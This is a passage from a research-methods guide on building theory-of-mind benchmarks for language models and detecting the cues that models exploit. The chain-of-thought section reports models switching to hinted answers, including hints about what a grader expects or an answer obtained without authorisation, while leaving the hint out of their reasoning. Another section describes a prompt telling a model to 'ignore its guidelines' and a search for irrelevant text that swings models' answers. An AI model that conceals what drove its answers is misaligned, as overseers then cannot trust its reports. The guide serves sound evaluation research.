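That gap is well below the 20-point threshold, but it is an average. On false beliefs about what the other character knows, the same program scored 46.3%, which is 21 points above guessing. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, scored only 27.8%. A benchmark that gives away few answers overall can still give away many on the questions a researcher cares about, so the baseline is worth calculating separately for each kind of question.

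### Counterbalance what cannot be deleted

Counterbalancing means combining the features of a story so that only the one under study predicts the answer. A good example is *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, in which Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on passages that some of the researchers had written for an earlier study. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage, takes a drink from the fridge and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David returns, and the passage breaks off after "David thinks the wine is in the".

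There are 12 such scenarios, and each varies in four ways:

- David is away when Marta moves the wine, or he is present.
- The last sentence has "thinks", or it has David go and look for the wine.
- The passage mentions the old place first, or the new one.
- The passage mentions the old place last, or the new one.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each scenario, or 192 passages. Every passage mentions both places exactly twice, so counting mentions is no help either. A model that always names the place mentioned last would do as follows:

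| What the character knows | Correct answer | Place mentioned last | Passages | Correct under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move | old | old | 48 | 48 |
| Missed the move | old | new | 48 | 0 |
| Saw the move | new | old | 48 | 0 |
| Saw the move | new | new | 48 | 48 |
| **Total** | | | **192** | **96 (50%)** |

Any rule that ignores what the character knows scores exactly 96 out of 192. The 192 passages form 96 pairs that differ only in the character's knowledge, and the correct answer reverses within each pair. Such a rule gives the same answer to both passages in a pair, so it gets one of them right. This holds for "name the first place", for "name the old place after 'thinks' and the new one otherwise", and for a model that picks the fridge because wine is more likely to be there. If a careless writer had put the correct place last in 144 passages, always naming the last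 place would have scored 75%.

The best of the 41 models scored 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%. The 613 people in the earlier study, who read one passage each, answered correctly about 82.7% of the time. In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities of the two places shifted reliably with what the character knew, always in the right direction. Trott and colleagues also tested seven other open models, most with about 70 billion parameters. All seven responded to the character's knowledge, and they scored between 57.8% and 73.4%. The researchers did not test frontier models, the most capable ones, because companies reveal too little about how they train them, so these figures don't measure how well the best current models do.

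Counterbalancing stops a simple rule from scoring above 50%, but a model can still use the rule some of the time. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) therefore compares scores between the two orders of events. In its stories, Anna paints a cup one colour, Ben paints it another, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw had acted first or last.

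A simple mixture would produce almost the same numbers. Suppose a model keeps track of what Carol saw in 72% of the stories and names the last colour in the other 28%. It is always right when the last colour is the correct answer and right 72% of the time when it is not, for an average of 86% and a gap of 28 points. Other mixtures are possible, but reporting only the average would hide them all. Three models with seven billion parameters did well in both orders, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no mistakes.

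### The word "thinks" as a cue

For writing a test, the most important result from Trott and colleagues is that the wording of the passage's last sentence affects the answer. "John thinks the book is in the..." pushes models towards the book's original location more than "John looks for the book in the..." does, whether or not John saw someone move the book. People show the same effect. In the statistical model of their answers, the odds of naming the original location were about 2.8 times as high after "thinks" as after "looks for" (a difference of 1.02 in the log-odds).

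Trott and colleagues suggest an explanation from linguistics. A speaker who believed John was right could have said that he *knows* where the book is, so "thinks" weakly implies that he is wrong. A model could learn this association from ordinary text, and the size of this effect in people is consistent with that, since it falls at the 49th percentile of the models. But the effect of what the character actually saw was larger in people than in any of the 41 models, so the kind of language experience these models had does not fully account for it.

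The push can change a score without any change in how well a model takes account of knowledge. Suppose a model's log-odds for the old place over the new one are always 1.5 higher when David was away than when he watched. Only the push from the verb varies:

| Push from the verb | Log-odds, David away | Log-odds, David watched | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | −1.8 | 1 of 2 |
| +1 | +0.7 | −0.8 | 2 of 2 |
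| +2 | +1.7 | +0.2 | 1 of 2 |

With no push, the model names the new place both times. With a moderate push it gets both answers right, and with a strong one it names the old place both times. The difference of 1.5 in the log-odds is a better measure of how much the character's knowledge affects the model's predictions, and is worth reporting alongside the percentage correct.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models. The word "thinks" raised scores on the false-belief passages and lowered them on the true-belief ones. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the character was mistaken, but worse when the character was right. A researcher who used only false-belief stories would see only the improvements. Kouwenhoven and colleagues caution that the models may still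 do some real reasoning about belief, since a learned association with "thinks" could help or hinder such reasoning.

Avoiding the word "thinks" doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rest of the question can also reveal what kind of reasoning it requires. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) asked models how many levels of belief each question in two benchmarks involved, and GPT-4o was nearly perfect. A model asked what Anne thinks Sally thinks can infer from the question that it should keep track of both characters' beliefs. Counterbalancing can't correct for this if every question has the same form. A question about where Sally will look reveals less, and mixing in questions about where the sandwich really is prevents a model from treating every item as a puzzle about belief.

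### The order of the answer options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice test can also be a cue. Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2023), in *HANS, are you clever?*, moved the right answer to the first or the last position in four benchmarks, including Social IQa, which asks about people's motives and reactions and gives three options per question. Alpaca, an early open model, scored 56.7% when the right answer came first and 29.6% when it came last, which is worse than guessing. Llama 2 did better, but still dropped from 69.9% to 60.4%.

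Those models are old, but presentation still affects results. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 models with people on a set of cognitive tasks that included 14 main questions about belief. Depending on how the researchers presented these questions, the models' average accuracy on them ranged from 77.8% to 87.7%, and the number of models that got all 14 right, and so appeared to have mastered the task, ranged from 16 to 34.

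The usual remedy is to ask each question several times, with the right answer in a different position each time. If the right answer appears once in each of three positions, a model that always chooses the first option scores exactly one third. A stricter rule is to count a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all three positions. Always choosing the first option then scores zero, and guessing at random each time scores 1/27, or 3.7%, on average.

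Leaving out the answer options is often simpler. Chandak and colleagues recommend that the model answer in its own words and that a judge model compare the reply with a reference answer. This removes any cues in the options, but cues in the story remain.

### A checklist for the text of a test

1. Delete the words that fix what the character knows, and have a program compare the two versions of each story. Any difference that remains is a possible leak.
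2. Run the model under test on these incomplete stories. With matched pairs, it should score close to 50%.
3. If there are answer options, train a small model on the options alone and test it on items it has not seen.
4. Ask a language model for simple rules that would produce the answers, and score each rule separately on each kind of question.
5. Cross the character's knowledge with the order of the places and the verb in the question. Confirm with a program that naming the first or the last place scores exactly half.
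6. Put the right option in every position equally often.
7. Report false-belief and true-belief scores separately, and break both down by order and wording.

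## Add a suspected cue and measure its effect

Deleting part of a prompt can show that a cue is available, but not that the model under test follows it. To test that, the experimenter adds the cue, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the answers move towards it. Pfungst tested Hans similarly, by deliberately making the small movements that he suspected were telling the horse when to stop.

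The simplest version uses pairs of prompts, as in *CogBias* (2026), a set of tests for biases in language models. Each item has one version with a trigger, such as a striking anecdote, and one without. If the answers differ, the trigger is the likely reason, but some answers change for unrelated reasons. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put this background rate at around 1 to 5%. Running the unchanged prompt twice shows how much of that rate comes from randomness. An added sentence may also distract the model simply by making the prompt longer, so it is better to compare two added sentences that differ only in the answer they point to.

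Adding a suspected cue can also show that it isn't responsible for a result. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), models claimed to have experiences after prompts that directed their attention to their own processing. To test whether the topic of consciousness was enough to produce these claims, the researchers had the models write about consciousness without the self-referential prompts. Almost none of them then claimed any experience, so the topic alone was not the cue, though the self-referential prompts might still contain another one.

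### The four-cell design

Suppose an experimenter suspects that a model names whichever place the story mentions last. She ends each Sally story with either "The table is made of oak" or "The couch is made of leather", neither of which has any bearing on what Sally knows. With false-belief stories and true-belief controls, this makes four cells. Here are invented results for 100 stories in each:

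| What Sally knows | Correct answer | Last sentence mentions | Cue and correct answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the move | table | table | agree | 94 |
| Missed the move | table | couch | conflict | 66 |
| Saw the move | couch | couch | agree | 90 |
| Saw the move | couch | table | conflict | 62 |

The model answers correctly in 92% of the stories where the cue agrees with the correct answer and in 64% of those where it conflicts, so an experimenter who had used only stories of the first kind would have reported 92% accuracy.

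Psychologists have a method for separating the two influences in such data. Larry Jacoby introduced it in 1991 to distinguish recollecting a word from merely finding it familiar. As Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, explains, it compares a condition in which two processes act together with one in which they oppose each other. Qureshi and Monk (2018), in *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation*, applied it to people judging how many dots they or a figure on a screen could see. For the Sally stories, the formulas are:

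knowing = P(correct when the cue agrees) − P(wrong when the cue conflicts) = 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56

following = P(wrong when the cue conflicts) / (1 − knowing) = 0.36 / 0.44 = 0.82

When the cue agrees with the correct answer, the model is right if it can find the answer without the cue, or if it can't and follows the cue. When the cue conflicts with the correct answer, the model is wrong only if it can't find the answer without the cue and follows the cue. Subtracting the probability of a wrong answer in the second case from the probability of a right answer in the first gives the probability that the model can find the answer without the cue. This model can do so in 56% of the stories, and it follows the cue in 82% of the others.

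A second model that is right 78% of the time in every cell would have the same average as the first and the same "knowing" estimate, 0.56 (0.78 − 0.22). Its "following" estimate would be 0.50, the same as for a model that ignored the cue and guessed. With two possible answers and equal numbers of stories, the average score is enough to calculate "knowing", but calculating "following" requires all four cell scores.

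These formulas assume that the cue matters only when the model doesn't know the answer. The model might instead use what it knows only when it doesn't follow the cue. A model that follows the cue in 28% of the stories, and is right in 89% of the rest, would produce the same 92% and 64%. The method also assumes that the two processes are independent, and Balota describes a long dispute over that assumption.

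An experimenter can test the assumptions by changing something that should affect only one of the estimates. Lindsay and Jacoby did this with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. When most of the words clashed with their colours, the estimated influence of reading the word fell from 0.56 to 0.30, while the estimate for naming the colour hardly changed (0.84 and 0.88). In the Sally stories, the experimenter could move the sentence about oak to the beginning, which should reduce "following" without changing "knowing".

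Log-odds describe the same results without assuming which process comes first. The log-odds of a correct answer are 2.44 when the cue agrees and 0.58 when it conflicts. The midpoint, 1.51, measures how strongly the story favours the correct answer, and the cue raises or lowers that value by 0.93.

All four cells are necessary, because a model that always answered against the cue would get every conflict item right. But a model that relies on the cue gets conflict items wrong, so researchers often write these items specially. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test set for models that classify whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but a model that relies on shared words will classify it as following.

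### Measuring many weak cues at once

A prompt contains many choices of wording that nobody would suspect of being cues. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, measured their effects by the thousand. They started from a template, which is a fixed question preceded by irrelevant text with slots in it. Each slot has a set of possible fillings:

| Irrelevant text | Slots | Options per slot |
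|---|---|---|
| A list of animals | 10 | 200 |
| A story about a walk, with each sentence paraphrased | 20 | 10 |
| The same story with different typing errors | 20 | 6 |
| Technical data about the request, such as time and region | 12 | 6 |

They combined each of these with three questions: whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and "Are you conscious?" That made 12 settings. For each setting, they filled the slots at random 12,000 times and recorded the log-odds of the two permitted answers, in 16 models that answered without reasoning first. Then they fitted a formula that simply adds up the effects of the fillings:

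predicted log-odds = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L)

Here *L* is the number of slots, s₁ is the filling of the first slot, β₁(s₁) is how much that filling shifts the answer, and β₀ is the starting point. If one paraphrase of the third sentence has a value of +0.4, the formula adds 0.4 regardless of the other sentences.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested the formula on prompts they had not used to fit it. It explained a median of about 75% of the variance in the log-odds, and between 54% and 93% for nine in ten combinations of model and setting. It did worst on typing errors. Some of the remaining variance comes from fillings that have a different effect together than apart. In a smaller experiment, they gave each of ten slots two possible animals and ran all 1,024 lists. The separate effects accounted for 87% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B, and adding the effects of pairs brought this to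 97%.

The formula also predicts which combinations will have the most extreme effects. The researchers ran the hundred highest-ranked and hundred lowest-ranked prompts and kept the most extreme prompt at each end. The gap between these two prompts averaged about ten times the standard deviation of the random prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, a model from Google, switching between two paraphrases of the story about a walk moved the probability of answering "yes" to "Are you conscious?" from almost 0 to almost 1. Nearly all of the 20 sentences contributed to this change, so a search for a single responsible phrase would have found nothing.

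A shorter example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Boix-Adsera and Tessler put six sentences of the story before the question about causing harm. With the original wording, Qwen3-8B answered "no" with a probability of 94%. With a paraphrase of each sentence, it answered "yes" with a probability of 99.93%. The log-odds of "yes" were:

before: ln(0.06 / 0.94) ≈ −2.75

after: ln(0.9993 / 0.0007) ≈ 7.26

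The shift is about 10.0, or about 1.7 per sentence if all six contributed equally. Under that assumption, the answer would have changed like this:

| Sentences paraphrased | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 99.6% |
| 6 | 99.93% |

A different set of paraphrases instead lowered the model's probability of "yes" to 0.000024%. This shift of 12.5 in log-odds was larger than the first.

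### What one prompt can show about a model's view of itself

If a model's answer to "Are you conscious?" depends on how someone described a walk in the woods, a single yes or no is poor evidence of a settled belief. But the extreme prompts came from a deliberate search among the 10²⁰ possible wordings of the 20-sentence story. If the log-odds of random prompts followed a normal curve, only about one prompt in 3.5 million would lie five or more standard deviations above the average.

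Ordinary changes in wording matter more when the model's average log-odds of answering "yes" are close to zero. Suppose the standard deviation between wordings is 1.5 in log-odds. If the average is zero, about two thirds of wordings will give a probability of "yes" between 18% and 82%. If the average is −4, a probability of about 2%, the same spread gives probabilities between 0.4% and 8%, so the answer will almost always be "no" whichever ordinary wording the experimenter chooses.

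Unlike the question about Sally's sandwich, none of the study's three questions has an answer that the model can work out from the prompt. The study therefore doesn't show that an irrelevant paragraph would make a model lose track of what Sally knows. Someone running a false-belief task would have to measure that separately.

Even without a search, a small change to the question can change a model's answers considerably. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 whether it was conscious, 25 times per wording. The answer was no 23 times and yes twice. When the prompt demanded one word and no hedging, the answer was no 15 times and yes nine times. When the prompt instructed the model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, the answer was yes 19 times. Šekrst compares this to demand characteristics, the features of an experiment that reveal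 to a subject what the experimenter hopes to find. The comparison fits the instruction to ignore the guidelines, but a demand for one word doesn't favour either answer. The model is far smaller than the chatbots most people use, so the effects may differ in size for those chatbots.

Asking several models the same question doesn't rule out cueing. Boix-Adsera and Tessler found that extreme prompts from one model usually pushed other models in the same direction, especially within a model family. This was clearest for lists of animals. Such lists may not be entirely irrelevant. The one that made Phi-4, a Microsoft model, claim consciousness included chimpanzees, whales and dolphins, while the opposite list had hornets and locusts. The models may have learned the same associations in training, so five models that agree on one prompt may all be following the same cue.

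Models that reason before answering are also susceptible. The researchers could not read these models' log-odds directly, so they ran each random prompt once and estimated the effects from the answers. They then tested the most promising prompts and ran the winners another 100 times, so that a lucky result during the search could not inflate the final figure. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, often changed their usual answer. These were the results for companies' closed models:

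| Model | Irrelevant text | Answer measured | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | animals | conscious: "yes" | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | animals | prefers 5 to 7 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | typing errors | right to cause harm: "yes" | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | themes of an essay collection | right to cause harm: "disagree" | 8% | 76% |

The researchers chose the first three cases after a trial run because these models did not give the same answer nearly every time. The table therefore gives little evidence about questions on which a model's answer is settled. The last result is less surprising than the others, since the themes included mercy, sacrifice and violence, which are somewhat related to causing harm.

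An experimenter can use the random half of this method without the search. She writes 20 irrelevant introductions or paraphrases, asks the same question after each, and reports the average and spread of the log-odds. Suppose one model says yes with a probability of 70% and another 40%, a difference of 1.25 in log-odds. If the standard deviation between wordings is 1.5 and each model is tested with one independently chosen wording, the standard error of the difference is 2.1, so the comparison is nearly worthless. With 20 wordings for each model, the standard error falls to 0.47, and a difference of 1.25 is unlikely to be luck.

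### Whether the model mentions the cue

It would be much easier to read a model's written reasoning and see whether it mentions a cue. To test how well this works, researchers add a hint whose effect they can measure. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with earlier models such as GPT-3.5, which justified the hinted answers without mentioning the hints. Chua and Evans followed the same steps with newer models:

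1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have a judge model decide whether the reasoning describes the hint's influence.

In one case, the question was which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. The correct answer was the Mississippian, but the hint pointed to the Hohokam. One reply said that the Mississippian seemed the best fit but that the professor's choice deserved respect. Another said only that the Hohokam were associated with the temple mounds. A reader who saw only the second reply would have thought it an ordinary mistake about archaeology.

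DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the professor's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. It described the hint's influence in 34% of such cases when the hint was a long argument for the wrong answer, and in 25% when it was a black square beside an option. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", all the models mentioned the influence close to 0% of the time.

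Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

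The rates also depended on the hint and on who did the scoring. Young used a single judge model, and for comparison a keyword search followed by a panel of three judge models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
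| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion probably comes from different definitions. The keyword search accepted any reasoning that included the professor's opinion, whereas the single judge had to decide whether the answer depended on it. A model can mention the opinion but conceal, or fail to detect, that it determined the answer. Differences in scoring may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen's, though Young's hints were also more explicit.

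An experimenter who reads only the final answers will miss most of the models' acknowledgments of the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged it in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its reasoning texts and never in its answers.

Some researchers think such studies judge models too harshly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be a true but incomplete account of the model's reasoning. They took reasoning texts that omitted the hint and replaced them with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the texts had influenced those answers. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how a hint could affect reasoning that never mentions it. The hint might bias the reasoning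 slightly at many points, without any single step depending on it.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for the same question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, there was a nearly 90% chance that at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or black squares. Repeated sampling is therefore worth trying, but the 90% doesn't mean that a single explanation is reliable. If each explanation has only a 14% chance of mentioning a hint, the chance that at least one of 16 mentions it is 1 − 0.86¹⁶, or 91%.

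For someone judging an experiment, the important case is an explanation that doesn't mention the suspected cue. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers depend on the cue, and that the model never mentions it in the other 70. The silent answers would then divide as follows:

| How often the model mentions a cue it followed | Answers with no mention | Of these, answers that depend on the cue |
|---|---|---|
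| 25% | 92.5 | 22.5 (24%) |
| 70% | 79 | 9 (11%) |
| 90% | 73 | 3 (4%) |

If a model mentions the cues it relies on 25% of the time, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its not mentioning a cue lowers the probability that the answer depends on that cue only from 30% to 24%. At 90%, the rate for the best model in Young's study, not mentioning a cue is fairly good evidence that the answer doesn't depend on it. But the hints in these studies were mostly explicit sentences, which a model can easily quote. When the cue is slight rewording spread across 20 sentences of a story, there is no such sentence to quote, so a model's failure to mention it should count for much less.

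A model's explanation is more useful for finding a cue than for ruling one out. If the professor appears in the explanation, the experimenter can remove his opinion from the prompt, or reverse it, and count how many answers change.

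## Change the familiar story so that its usual answer is wrong

An experimenter can delete, balance or add most cues in a prompt. In a classic test, though, the story itself may be the cue. Psychologists have published stories like Sally's since 1983, usually with the answers, and language models learn from the papers, textbooks and websites that repeat them. A model that recognises the story can give the usual answer, the object's old location, without working out what Sally knows. To test whether the model is doing more than recognising the story, the experimenter changes it so that the usual answer is wrong.

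### Why rewording is not enough

Test items are contaminated when they, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data. The obvious remedy is to reword them. *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (van Dijk, 2025) describes tests of 11 models with three degrees of rewording. Level 0 is the published story, Level 1 changes superficial details such as names and objects, and Level 2 is a completely new scenario that keeps only the phenomenon under test, such as a false belief about someone else's belief. According to Keller and Eisenmann, large models such as GPT-4 passed the original story about what Sally thinks Anne believes, but models did not always pass the rewritten ones.

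A drop between level 0 and level 2 suggests that the familiar wording was helping. The absence of a drop is less informative, because the character is mistaken at all three levels and the outdated belief is always the right answer. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) shows how much of a story can survive rewording. In one story, Mark finds a bottle full of beer labelled "wine". In another, a computer engineer finds a hard drive that contains audio files but is labelled "video files". The stories share few words, but "beer" and "audio files" fill the same place in the sentence, "full of" and "contains" mean the same thing here, and both characters read a false label, so a model that has learned to repeat the label gets both right.

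Contamination does not guarantee a high score either. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large collection of benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 43% on one of these benchmarks, which is about who knows and who merely thinks something. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%.

### Forty new stories and eight changes

Kosinski's stories were new when he used them. A research assistant wrote them in August 2021, and the models had been trained on text collected before September 2021. Twenty of the stories were about containers with false labels, like Sam's bag of popcorn, and twenty were about objects that someone moves while the owner is away.

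The first version of *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) reported that OpenAI's davinci-002 solved 70% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds, and that its successor, davinci-003, solved 90%. In that version, the character was mistaken in every story.

Within weeks, Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of the stories and changed each in four ways. The first was Sam's bag. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. After each change, davinci-003 completed a sentence about what the character believes or thinks:

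| Change to the story | Usual answer, now wrong | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98% |
| A friend tells Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and Sam believes her | chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% |
| Both containers are transparent | first container | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box, and John looks around | basket | 97% |
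| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat, and John believes him | basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99% |

Some of these failures depended on the question. When the model had to complete "She loves eating" instead of "She believes that the bag is full of" in the transparent-bag story, it favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. Ullman had reported an error on this question too in an earlier draft, and he traced the difference to an accidental double space in the prompt. When asked where Mark would *look* for the cat, the model favoured the basket by only 54% to 43%.

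Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine gives the right answer to a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, we suspect that it has memorised a table, not that it is 99% of the way to multiplying. Kosinski replies that eight changes to two stories, chosen because the model failed on them, don't show how often it fails. He adds that a model might get the transparent bag story wrong because it does not understand transparency.

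Both points are reasons to write changed versions of every story. Kosinski did so in his revision. For the stories about moved objects, he added three controls. In one, John is still in the room when Mark moves the cat. In another, Mark phones John to tell him where the cat is. In the third, Mark plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket. Kosinski also swapped the two places in all four versions. As with the popcorn stories, a task counted as solved only if every answer was correct.

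| Model | Original stories, no controls | Revised stories, no controls | Revised stories with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | – | 75% |

The older davinci-002, which had seemed to match six-year-olds, now solved 5% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 90% of the tasks about containers and 60% of those about moved objects, or 75% overall. The version that Kosinski published in 2024 uses the same scoring rule and reports the same overall score for GPT-4, which he compares with the performance of six-year-olds.

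### Score pairs and sets, not single answers

Suppose a system always names the outdated place. It gets every false-belief story right and every true-belief control wrong. On a balanced set, with equal numbers of each, it scores 50%. If the experimenter counts a pair only when both members are right, it scores zero. The table compares it with other systems, assuming two possible answers per story and independent errors in the last three rows:

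| How the system answers | False-belief stories | Balanced set | Both of a pair | All of a set of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the outdated place | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the real place | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Is right 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 81% | 43% |
| Is right 98% of the time | 98% | 98% | 96% | 85% |

The chance level for a set of eight is (1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.4%. A model that guesses on 40 such sets has a 14.5% chance of solving at least one, so a single solved set is weak evidence. Kosinski also required the eight answers about reality to be right, which lowers the chance level for one task to 1 in 65,536.

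Averaging over single prompts inflates the score of a model that always names the real contents even more than that of a model that repeats the label on Sam's bag. The character has a true belief in three of Kosinski's four versions, so the first model would get 14 of the 16 prompts right, or 87.5%, but solve no tasks.

Strict scoring magnifies small, random errors. A model with independent errors would solve 75% of Kosinski's tasks if it got about 98% of prompts right, and 20% if it got about 90% right. The gap between GPT-4 and davinci-003 could therefore in principle come from a difference of eight percentage points on single prompts. Reporting the score for single answers as well, separately for each version of the story, would help show whether errors are random, because random errors will appear in all versions, while errors from following a rule will be concentrated in one or two.

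### Changing every story

Shapira and colleagues tested 15 models on six sets of social reasoning tasks. For one of these sets they took Kosinski's original stories and wrote up to four changed versions of each, following Ullman. These are the results for questions about belief in the stories about moved objects:

| Version | davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else in the story | 93.8% | 68.8% |
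| "On" instead of "in" | 71.4% | 0% |
| Transparent containers | 66.7% | 0% |

GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the unchanged false-belief stories. A model that had lost track of the changed stories would guess and get about half right. A score of zero means that GPT-4 reliably gave the usual answer. The older model's higher scores don't show that it understood more, since a model that often names the real place gets these versions right without taking into account what the character can see.

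GPT-4 did better on some changes than others. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and in Kosinski's study it usually answered correctly if Sam opened the bag and looked inside. It failed when it had to infer what the character could see.

A model can also give the usual answer to a story that was not designed to trick it. Shapira and colleagues gave ChatGPT a story in which Natalie and Michal are in a room, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while both are still there. ChatGPT replied that Natalie would look in box A because she had not witnessed the move.

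Nickel, Schrewe and Flek (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, used a wider range of changes. They applied up to ten kinds of change to each of seven stories. Five kinds came from Ullman, and the new ones included irrelevant extra facts, a message from someone the character does not trust, and something that changes by itself, such as green mangoes turning red as they ripen. Including the unchanged stories, this made 68 versions, each with 16 prompts following Kosinski's design, for a total of 1,088 prompts.

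The four open models that Nickel and colleagues tested got between 58% and 74% of single prompts right, but solved at most 3 of the 68 complete sets (4.4%). The changes alone do not explain these failures, because three of the four models solved none of the seven unchanged stories either. The best model, Llama-2-70B, got 73.2% of single prompts right with or without transparent containers. Only the stories about automatic changes were much harder for every model, with scores of 39 to 54%. We can learn little about familiarity from a test of this kind unless the model can pass the original story, and these models mostly could not. Nickel and colleagues expected more advanced models to solve some of the changed stories.

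### Newer models on newly written changes

Kosinski's stories and Ullman's changes have been online since 2023, so a newer model that answers the transparent-bag story correctly may have learned that particular answer. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) therefore wrote a new story for each of Ullman's principles. They tested four reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude, which they also ran with its reasoning switched off.

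A correct answer with sound reasoning earned 1, a nearly correct one or a mistake that the model later corrected earned 0.5, and a wrong one earned 0. Each score below is the average of two questions:

| Change | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box with a false label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Driver who cannot read a road sign | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
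| Friend says what is in the box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Character wrote the false label himself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Flower moved between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower moved from *on* a chest to *on* a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phone call about the move | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0.71** | **0.50** | **0.68** | **0.64** | **0.64** |

All five systems had perfect scores on the ordinary Sally–Anne stories about what one character believes, and only Grok 3 mini made errors (scoring 0.67) on those about what one character thinks another believes. So the changes to the stories did make a difference here. Most of the changes that davinci-003 had failed on now caused little trouble, and Claude did better with reasoning than without. But no system gave the right answer to the story about the flower on the suitcase. Claude's reasoning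 summary described it as a "classic false belief task", and recognising this type of story led the model to the wrong conclusion that Adu would look for the flower on the chest, where Adu had left it.

When each change is tested with only one story, a badly written story can distort the result. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question, but in the new story Adu only enters it, so a reader could reasonably wonder whether Adu has seen the suitcase yet. De Haan and colleagues suspect that both flower stories require a mental picture of the scene. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, attribute many failures with transparent containers to models not making a common-sense inference about seeing.

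De Haan and colleagues also draw on benchmark results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2025). One of the benchmarks was a paraphrased version of ToMi, with separate scores for false and true beliefs:

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
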